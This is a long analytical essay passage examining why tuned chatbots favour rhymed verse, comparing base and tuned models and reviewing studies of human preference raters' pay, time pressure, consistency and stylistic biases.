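A chatbot's rhyming is weak evidence of raters' influence unless its base model rhymed less. Neither Walsh and colleagues nor Matthews and Hamilton tested base models. Branwen tried a quick comparison with davinci-002, which OpenAI offered as a replacement for the original GPT-3 and described as not trained to follow instructions. He gave it a single sentence announcing a non-rhyming poem in free verse, and it produced a rambling, unrhymed poem called "Pizza" that soon turned into what read like an event announcement. GPT-4, given the same sentence and title, wrote neat quatrains full of rhymes, and all four lines of the last stanza rhymed.

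This vivid contrast rests on one poem from each model, and the two models differ in much more than tuning. davinci-002 is far weaker and was trained on different text. Branwen fairly argues that GPT-4's failure to avoid rhyme can't be due to low ability if a much weaker model can avoid it. But showing that tuning was responsible would require a comparison with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI never offered to the public.

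Heuser compared a better pair, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, which share the same training text before tuning. Heuser gave each version the first five lines of historical poems and had it complete them at their original length. Completions that closely matched the real poem were excluded, so that memorized text wouldn't be counted as the model's style. For poems by postwar poets, the base model's completions rhymed about 10% of the time and the tuned model's about 60%. The tuned model also rhymed more for every earlier period.

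This is the best evidence that something in tuning pushes models towards rhyme. The tuned model rhymed more often than not, even when given five lines of mostly unrhymed poetry. The base model rhymed 10% of the time, fairly close to the poets' 4%. The result also bears on Branwen's later suggestion that so much chatbot text now circulates that even untuned models imitate it. If the Llama 3.1 base model was imitating chatbots, it wasn't doing so enough to rhyme like one.

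The comparison has two problems. A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, so the same prompt sets the two versions slightly different tasks. More important, tuning combines several methods. Heuser describes the tuned Llama as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, list supervised tuning on example answers, DPO, and rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best. Raters' choices can enter through DPO and rejection sampling. But the jump from 10% to 60% could have come from supervised tuning, which reflects whoever or whatever wrote the example answers.

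West and Potts also print 30 short poems from the larger of their two Llama 3.1 base models and two tuned descendants of it. They simply asked each model for four-line poems on everyday topics, and their appendix shows five from each on coffee and five on sleep. Half of the base model's ten poems don't rhyme, while all 20 from the tuned models do, at least loosely. The sample is small, and the tuned poems repeat one another, which makes it effectively smaller. Three of one tuned model's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly".

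Base models seem to rhyme fairly often when asked for a short poem, and much less when continuing a modern one. If raters pushed the rate of rhyme from 50% to 100%, they would account for a smaller share of the rhyming than if they pushed it from 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured how often base models rhyme on open requests with a decent number of poems.

### Other places the rhymes could come from

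Heuser tested the alternative explanation that models rhyme because the poems in their training text do. In several collections of published verse, the poems that had probably been in the training text rhymed about as often as those that probably hadn't. To sort the poems for OLMo 2, whose training text is public, Heuser searched that text for their lines. For closed models, Heuser tested whether the model could recite each poem.

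That rules out the possibility that developers happened to collect the rhymed half of the literary canon, but amateur verse from the web could still skew the training text towards rhyme. Rettberg's blog post *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?* (2026), about a reading group's discussion of a related article by Heuser, reports this objection from Marianne Gunderson, who studies fan fiction. She argues that most verse on the internet is by amateurs, who may rhyme far more than published poets do. Heuser had noted that 84% of the training text came from the web and only 0.16% from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and expected the web's share to make rhyme less likely. Gunderson expects the opposite, and neither has counted the amateur poems.

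Gunderson's objection fits the Llama results better than it may seem to. Five lines of a postwar poem prompt a base model to continue in the style of literary verse, where rhyme is rare. The word "poem" alone may prompt something closer to a birthday verse on a personal website. Tuning could then raise the rate of rhyme without anyone rewarding it, by moving the model away from literary magazine verse and towards the friendly, all-purpose poem that people might expect from a helpful assistant. On this account, raters increase rhyme indirectly by rewarding warmth and clarity, because warm, clear poems on the web tend to rhyme.

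The example answers used in supervised tuning may be another cause. The Whitman study shows that examples can have a much larger effect in training than in a prompt. Some further training on one poet moved Curie most of the way to that poet's style, while 17 poems in a prompt barely changed GPT-4's style.

How much of tuning's effect comes from the supervised stage hasn't been measured for verse, but West and Potts measured it for predictability in games. They used Tülu 3, an open tuning recipe that lets researchers test the supervised stage separately. In a version of hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and an opponent with access to its probabilities searched the most likely spot, so a predictable model lost. The large base model finished 51 points ahead (the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost). The model with supervised tuning alone was 6 points ahead, and the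 one with the full recipe was 34 behind. A little over half of the decline had happened before any preference training. In rock paper scissors, it was about a third. If the habit of rhyming develops in the same way, blaming it entirely on raters' comparisons would considerably overstate their part. West and Potts left the supervised-only model out of their poetry experiment, where it would have been the most useful comparison.

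There is plenty of evidence that tokenisation handicaps language models by hiding the sound of words from them. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to pick out the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven languages. In English, on a scale from 0 to 1, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.88, and a simple program that looks for recurring pairs of line endings reached 0.86. The language models scored between 0.57 and 0.67. They missed "praise" and "days", which look different, and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which look a little alike. Sometimes they imposed a familiar rhyme scheme on a poem that didn't have it, pairing "head" with "stallion" because they mistook a ballad for couplets.

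A model that can't tell whether two lines rhyme will have trouble checking that its own lines don't. This would help explain why GPT-4, in Ladish's experience, made up bizarre justifications when told to show its work, but it is a poor explanation of why a model rhymes in the first place. A model that can't judge sound should produce fewer good rhymes, and in languages with less training text it does. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that language models working alone produced valid Greek poems less than 4% of the time, against 73% when a program checked the sounds and sent failures back. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a model through prompts for seven months. It learned to write coherent free verse in Hebrew, but they couldn't teach it consistent rhyme and metre. This doesn't show what the model would have written without coaching, but it does show that a tuned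 model can write free verse. It also suggests that the pull towards rhyme may depend on a large supply of familiar English rhymes.

The Llama comparison is even stronger evidence against tokenisation as the sole cause. The base and tuned models split words into the same tokens, yet the tuned model rhymed six times as often on modern poems. Tokenisation could still matter in combination with tuning if, as Branwen proposes, tuned models fall back on memorized rhymes. If so, a long poem should drift back into rhyme, which Branwen says happens with ChatGPT.

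Vague prompts partly explain why models rhyme by default, but explain little of why they rhyme when asked not to. "Write a poem" leaves the form to the model, and Walsh and colleagues found in related experiments that naming a particular author seemed to produce more complex verse. Matthews and Hamilton likewise advise users who want something unusual to avoid ambiguous requests. In Heuser's averages, rhyme fell from 95% on open requests to 53% on requests for unrhymed verse. But a user who writes "does NOT rhyme" or supplies 17 poems by Whitman is not being vague.

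### What raters have compared

All of this evidence concerns the models' output. No published study appears to have asked raters to choose between matched rhymed and unrhymed poems, so the claim that raters mark down unrhymed poems more than the poems deserve rests on inference. Rettberg suspects that the judgements of hurried, underpaid people who don't read poetry are to blame, but can't think of a good method for studying their effect on rhyme and metre.

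West and Potts come closest, because they had people recruited online judge poems from a base model and models tuned from it. The participants compared pairs of poems on one of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). Separate tasks asked them which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. Each of the 12 combinations of topic and question had 15 poems, five from each of three models, and 60 comparisons, making 720 comparisons in all. West and Potts used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the comparisons into rankings.

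Base-model poems won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. Tuned models won three of the four contests for preference, where base-model poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, worse than the middle rank of 8. Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people whose choices train a reward model have similar preferences, the model will learn to reward pleasant verse and learn little about originality.

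That gives critics of the raters some support, though the experiment is small. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so another batch of judges could easily change an individual ranking. The experiment also doesn't test free verse, because West and Potts asked for four lines, a length that suggests a quatrain, and didn't specify whether the poems should rhyme. The base model's poems differ from the others in far more than rhyme. One compares coffee to a drop of poison, and a reader might reasonably prefer a poem about a morning pick-me-up for that reason alone. In the two contests whose poems West and Potts print, the winners for originality both rhyme, so the judges could evidently find originality in rhymed verse.

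The size of the raters' preference can't be worked out from the models' behaviour either, because the answer depends on how strongly training penalises leaving the reference policy. If preference training alone had taken Llama from 10% rhymed completions to 60%, the odds of rhyming would have risen from 1 to 9 to 3 to 2, a factor of 13.5. Under the formula for the ideal tuned model, a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would allow a slight preference to produce that change, with raters choosing the rhymed poem 56% of the time. With a strong penalty (β = 1), they would have had to choose it 93% of the time.

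## How raters work and how stable their choices are

The calculation treats raters as a single voter with a settled taste, whether they would have had to pick the rhymed poem 56% of the time or 93%. Real raters are thousands of people who follow written instructions, often under time pressure, and don't always make the same choice twice. Their working conditions affect what they can notice in a poem, and their consistency affects whether their recorded choices reflect a taste or mostly guesses.

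### From 40 contractors to 10,000

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a firm that sells labelled data. The group was small enough for OpenAI to answer their questions in a shared chat room, and it told them to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

Companies now buy much of this work in bulk. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer and vendor agree on the instructions and the vendor delivers the raters' choices in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer spends the first weeks calibrating the raters and expects to throw out more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. The buyer's early corrections presumably influence what the raters reward later.

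Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, is one of the largest vendors. A January 2026 Wall Street Journal story, carried by Mint, reported that Mercor had hired over 30,000 contractors in the previous year. An AI interviews applicants, and those hired must install time-tracking software. Poets could earn up to $150 an hour for improving AI's grasp of "poetic structure, literary nuance and emotional expression". OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

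The poets' rate is the top of the range, and other raters earn far less. A journalist who worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, told Nieman Lab that most projects averaged $17 to $20 an hour. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a British worker reports starting at $15 an hour, with 12 hours of unpaid training on top of 36 paid hours, which works out to about $11 an hour overall.

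Not all of these workers fit Branwen's description of raters who never read poetry. WIRED reported in 2025, according to a Slashdot summary, that contractors needed a master's degree or a doctorate to join Google's "super rater" programme, and that they typically included writers, teachers and people from creative fields. But Branwen was writing about the raters behind the first ChatGPT, and a better-read workforce in 2025 is weak evidence about them. Mercor's advertised rate also doesn't show how many poets it hired, or whether they compare poems, write them or do something else.

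### What a rater has time to check

InstructGPT's contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, then answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up or contained violence. None of the questions concerned style or originality. The Outlier journalist did much of her rating in 30-minute blocks, using a rubric. For a cover letter, she checked that it used the experience named in the job description, made grammatical sense and had the right tone. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, many advertisements for such work list "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow" as requirements.

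Clients can cut the time allowed for each task without warning. A communications specialist whom Bianet, a Turkish news site, calls Victoria worked for a data firm on a contract for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client cut the time per task, and she and her colleagues lost their pay for tasks that ran over. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. This is one person's account, but complaints about pace go back at least to 2023, when a contractor for the data firm Appen wrote to the US Congress that the speed it demanded would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

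These conditions favour whatever a rater can check in seconds, so Branwen's point that rhyme is easier to judge than free verse would matter more here. Judging whether the line breaks in a free-verse poem are effective takes a second reading, and raters may have no time for one and no place on the form to record their judgement. Other contractors also check the raters' work, which adds to the pressure, because "the rhyme breaks down in the third stanza" is easier to defend to a reviewer than "this one stayed with me".

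All of this is inferred from how raters work, and nobody appears to have tested it on literary writing by giving some raters more time or a different rating form. The closest evidence is slight. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators agreed more about whether two answers had the same form than about whether they had the same meaning. They were judging similarity, not quality, so the result supports only the premise that people agree more easily about form.

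LMArena's volunteers complicate the argument too. They are unpaid and have no rubric, yet Surge AI accuses them of the same weakness for whatever looks impressive. If Surge is right, most people may read a chatbot's answers hastily, and paid raters would bring that habit to the job.

Instructions can also push raters to work against the habits that critics blame on them. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate and critique replies to real ChatGPT prompts. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, they score several versions of a reply from 1 to 7, and the style targets in the project's documents are fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained language. This makes it harder to infer raters' taste from a finished model's style, which may reflect the taste of whoever wrote the instructions.

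### Raters who let a machine choose

Some contractors use AI to do their judging for them. Cox spoke to three who worked on OpenAI projects, all anonymous because their employers forbid them to talk to the press. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and another admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers look for repetitive words, frequent dashes and very fast submissions, and one document forbids them to tell raters what gave them away. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using AI to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches.

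A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either paid "zero attention to the results" and chose randomly or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

These are accounts from four people, and nobody has published a count. A small share of random or deliberately wrong choices would act like careless clicks, weakening the raters' lean without reversing it. Copying a chatbot could strengthen the lean. In the invented example where raters choose the rhymed poem 60% of the time, suppose one rater in five asks a chatbot which poem is better, and the chatbot picks the rhymed poem 90% of the time. The share of choices for the rhymed poem rises to 66%, and the score gap grows from 0.41 to 0.66. The chatbot's preferences are then recorded as human judgement. Raters who use AI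 only to write up their reasons still make the choice themselves.

### Agreeing with others and with oneself

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors doesn't seem to have come from the screening test, since a second group from the same vendors agreed 77% of the time without taking it. Agreement rates also depend on how researchers treat ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when a tie counted as a separate answer and 81% when the researchers left ties out.

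Very different groups of raters could produce an agreement rate like 73%. Two raters picked at random would agree 73% of the time if every comparison split raters 84 to 16 and all of them were sure of their choice. They would also agree 73% of the time if 46% of comparisons had an obvious winner and everyone chose at random on the rest. The first group has real and differing tastes, while the second has no preference on more than half of the comparisons. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two groups, because raters in the first would always repeat their choice and those in the second would repeat it 73% of the time.

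Researchers rarely ask raters to judge the same pairs twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on personal facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, as would be expected if they had an 80% chance of choosing their favoured answer each time. They stuck with their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, which is not far from chance. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but it led the researchers to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

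The choice between the goldfish poems would surely fall among the slight preferences. A stable taste in verse would have to show in close comparisons like this one, because a pair with one plainly bad poem shows only that raters can spot a bad poem.

People may be more consistent when they describe texts than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated 24 pairs of answers again after a long delay, with the two answers in reverse order. They gave 18 of the pairs the same score for similarity of form on a five-point scale, and the average change was a quarter of a point.

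### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues tested raters' consistency on a larger scale, using two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on ordinary and contentious subjects. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to find pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, and they called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the 20% for all pairs combined, which suggests that the raters with the most pairs were among the most consistent.

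They then sorted 44 cases from PRISM into four types. In each case, one person had given exactly the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | An exchange of greetings: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
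| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here one that hasn't settled | A reply condemning anyone who leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 44 cases were selected because their scores disagreed, which excluded firm preferences. The 57% figure therefore does not mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The distinction between the first two types also depends on a judgement about content. The researchers counted inconsistent scores as a non-attitude if they thought the exchange gave nobody a reason to have a view. Under that rule, a rater's inconsistent scores for free verse could fall under either type, depending on whether the person sorting the cases thinks poems give people a reason to have a view.

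PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so its test of consistency used three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

On a 100-point harm scale, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their summary, Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13 points as the effect of removing the most inconsistent raters, but in their detailed results it is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that gap. Some of the gap may come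 from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

These judgements were about harm, not prose or verse, so it remains unknown whether inconsistent raters tend to prefer rhyme, dislike it or have no preference. A company also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

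### Habits that survive the noise

A rater can be inconsistent on single items and still have a consistent preference. Someone with a 60% chance of picking the rhymed poem in any pair would make the same choice on a retest only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Over several hundred pairs, the preference for rhyme would be clear.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. With the influence of the sentences themselves reduced, a program identified who had produced a single answer and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 answers and explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. The program probably relied partly on how each person wrote explanations, which raters who only click don't provide.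 But the four also differed in their verdicts, with one answering "neutral" more often than the others.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) used five datasets in which 101 readers had scored 1,471 short narratives. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes of sentiment, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. One group of readers attended mostly to readability and richness of vocabulary and the other to theme and rhetorical variety, a division that largely followed expertise. This suggests that people bring recognisable priorities to fiction, though the method ranks how much a feature matters to a reader without showing whether the reader wants more or less of it. The study also didn't retest readers to see whether their priorities lasted, and it covered no poetry.

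Raters' personal habits affect a model more when fewer people share the work. Suppose raters pick the rhymed poem 50% of the time on average, with individuals typically 15 percentage points above or below that. If 40 raters divide the work equally, their average will typically differ from 50% by about 2.4 points, depending on who happens to be hired. At β = 0.1, a difference of that size in favour of rhyme would take the invented model from 30% rhymed poems to 53%. With 10,000 raters, the typical difference is 0.15 points, and the model would end up at about 31%. The growth of the industry should therefore have made individual quirks less important and increased the relative weight of whatever raters have in common, such as instructions, vendors and time limits. Individual quirks would matter more again in a project that sent all its poems to a dozen poets.

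Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because they would need records linking each choice to the person who made it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference data open to researchers often has timestamps but doesn't reliably identify raters, and usually lacks their workload, breaks and time on task. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate an output twice. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. MultiPref, which Ferrara and colleagues used, is one of the few public datasets that identify raters. After they removed ties, it held 30,847 judgements by 227 people, with four people judging each pair. Researchers could use it to test whether individual raters consistently prefer longer answers or heavier formatting.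 Testing whether they consistently prefer rhyme would require a similar dataset of poems, and nobody appears to have published one.

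## What raters reward in writing

No published experiment appears to have tested raters' taste for rhyme directly, but several have tested the appeal of confident prose, familiar phrasing, heavy formatting and words such as "delve", which critics also trace to raters. An ideal experiment would show an AI company's own contractors pairs of texts that differ in a single feature. The researchers who controlled the texts most closely instead used paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, while those who studied the choices of companies' raters could not control the texts.

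Style could influence many of these choices. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters compared pairs of answers that already had helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. When the two scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that comparisons pick up small differences in quality that the scale misses, but raters may also just have liked how one answer was written.

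### Confident answers get away with more errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added hidden instructions to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" way, to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to use simple or complex language. One group of Prolific workers, all native English speakers, scored the answers for quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 of the 1,500 answers.

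| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p per pair of answers. Since the study's median pay was over £13 an hour, a typical pair would have taken less than three minutes. A confident tone may have persuaded them that they didn't need to look anything up.

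Each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 answers, 6 to 14 of which had errors, and Hosking and colleagues accept that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. They also took the most common of four workers' verdicts on each answer, so an error that only one worker noticed wouldn't be counted. That lowers the crowd's figures in every row, but it doesn't explain why they fall as the researchers' figures rise.

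It is harder to tell whether raters like confidence for its own sake. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated strongly (0.68). Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers written without a hidden instruction. However, the workers were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a persuasive answer is partly just a good one. The cautious instruction also told models to write as if they were "unfamiliar with the topic", which made some answers so useless that raters would mark them down whatever they thought of hedging. In one cautious answer to a question about sloe gin, the model said it knew little about the drink and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

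In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores with ten kinds of error in 900 answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When workers saw an answer to a different question, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither of those depends on the question. Raters' overall impression of an answer evidently affects how they judge its specific qualities. If they treat verse the same way, someone who finds an unrhymed poem odd might mark it down for clarity too.

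Raters' scores also depend on what they have just been thinking about. Workers who checked for errors before giving an overall score weighted errors more heavily than workers who gave only the score. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors gave the overall score first, though after a day on the job they would have known which questions came next.

Hosking and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive. At any given quality score, answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere had tuned Command on preference scores by a different method. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two models also differ in size, training text and much else, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

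### Hedging costs more than certainty earns

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four preference datasets, three from OpenAI and Anthropic and one synthetic. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" appeared slightly less often in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). Hedges such as "I'm not sure" did worse, appearing in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than both.

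Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues may explain this. They asked 25 people in the United States about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", so the rest of the answer couldn't influence them. Participants then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on both emphatic and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. A plain statement already sounds sure, so an answer gains little from extra emphasis and loses a lot from a hedge. But participants were deciding what to trust, and a rater may have other reasons for choosing an answer.

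This fits the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, in which caution lowered an answer's score more than assertiveness raised it. It also suggests that critics who complain of assertive prose are often noticing a lack of hedging.

The datasets are valuable because much of their content came from people doing the kind of work that trains real models. But Zhou and colleagues could not control for the quality of the answers. When they tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often, and the gap between 4.47% and 5.02% is small enough that this could explain all of it. Instructions can also push raters toward hedged answers, as OpenAI suspected when InstructGPT hedged too much.

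*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which stand in for human raters, by adding a hedge to answers and changing nothing else. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Human raters might penalize hedging less.

### A preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame mode collapse on what they call typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour conventional text. They draw on a good deal of psychology. People tend to like things they have met before, and they take text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore describe a rater's score as merit plus a bonus for being predictable:

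r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true(x, y) is the real merit of response y to prompt x, and ε(x) is a noise term. The probability π_ref(y | x), taken from a base model, measures how typical the response is. The weight α sets the size of the bonus for typicality. If α is zero, raters judge on merit alone.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Within these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

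The helpfulness scores come from human raters, but the measure of typicality comes from a language model, and nobody asked the raters whether a response felt familiar. For example, the words in one answer might be on average 1.65 times as probable as those in another, a difference of 0.5 in log-probability per token. If the α of 0.57 works as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap is about 0.29, and raters would choose the more predictable answer 57% of the time.

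Answers matched on correctness can still be rambling, incomplete or badly organised, and a base model may well assign such answers a lower probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that machine text sampled to be improbable is often defective, although good human writing isn't the most probable text either. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a sensible preference for coherence. The people who judged poems for West and Potts preferred pleasant poems to original ones, which gives independent support for the bias, but those poems weren't matched for quality either.

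*Verbalized Sampling* also includes a derivation that connects raters' taste for the familiar with mode collapse. Putting the score above into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is the same for all responses of equal merit, so the tuned model's probabilities for them are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ (gamma). Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

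This could make a model rhyme more even if no rater likes rhyme. Imagine a base model that can write 730 equally good poems on a topic. It writes each of 700 free-verse poems 0.1% of the time and each of 30 stock rhymed poems 1% of the time, so 30% of its output rhymes. With γ at 2, the share that rhymes rises to 81%, because each rhymed poem was ten times as likely as each free-verse poem, even though free verse was more common overall. This may be why a tuned Llama rhymes so much more than its base model, but nobody has checked whether rhymed poems are the likeliest individual texts. The measured α can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the estimate used averages per token and the derivation uses the probability of a whole response.

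If typicality bias is real, collecting more choices from raters won't remove it, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes. The paper also reports that supervised tuning can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the text it imitates, depending on the model and the data, so the loss of variety that West and Potts found at the supervised stage is not inevitable. Tuned models also seem to retain much variety that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several responses with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did.

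### Lists, bold text and emojis

The largest body of human evidence on formatting comes from votes by visitors to LMArena's site. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 49,865 of these votes. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winners and 15.8% of losers, and an affirmative tone in 7.3% of winners and 6.5% of losers. Bold text and lists were also more common in winners.

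Zhang and colleagues conclude that people, unlike GPT-4 when it acted as the judge, don't prefer answers with emojis or links. Links appeared in 1.20% of winning answers and 1.08% of losing ones, a difference too small to mean much. GPT-4 also tended to favor the other features more than people did. These votes support Surge AI's complaint about length and bold type, but not its complaint that emojis help developers climb the public ranking.

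The votes don't reliably show whether people like formatting for its own sake, because they compare answers from more than 70 models, and the better models of the time may also have used more lists. If so, a voter who chose the more accurate answer would have chosen the one with more lists, even without caring about lists. Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs by removing a feature from answers that had it, but they showed the 200 pairs for each feature only to models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with models on isolated surface features, and found that the features correlated positively with trained models' preferences (0.36) and weakly negatively with people's (−0.12). On that evidence, a fondness for padding and polish may come more from the reward models than from the raters.

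Paid raters often have instructions about formatting, so they may react to it differently from raters without such instructions. Lambert counts length and formatting among the easier biases to detect and correct in preference data. He thinks sycophancy is harder, because it reflects human tendencies that raters' instructions seldom cover.

### The dispute over "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. The likely reason is that scientists had begun to write with ChatGPT, which overused the word. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that this overuse might come from cheap outsourced labour in Africa. Words like "delve" may be more common in varieties of English such as Nigerian English, and raters who spoke those varieties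 could have passed their vocabulary on to the model.

Juzek and Ward tested this by searching the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it sounds, because the samples from most countries contain about a million words, and "delve" appears only once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and news text. Even if Nigerians used "delve" twice as often as other people, a sample of that size would be unlikely to show the difference.

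There are other reasons to doubt that the overused words come from raters' regional dialects. Juzek and Ward cite *Time* magazine's 2023 report on OpenAI's Kenyan workers as evidence that such labour comes from poorer countries, but those workers were helping to make ChatGPT less toxic, which is a different job from choosing the better of two pieces of prose. The overused words also changed quickly between models. In abstracts that Juzek and Ward generated, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words with GPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. A regional dialect doesn't change that fast, although OpenAI may have hired different raters or discouraged certain words. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which Juzek and Ward think could reflect the taste of younger people in general.

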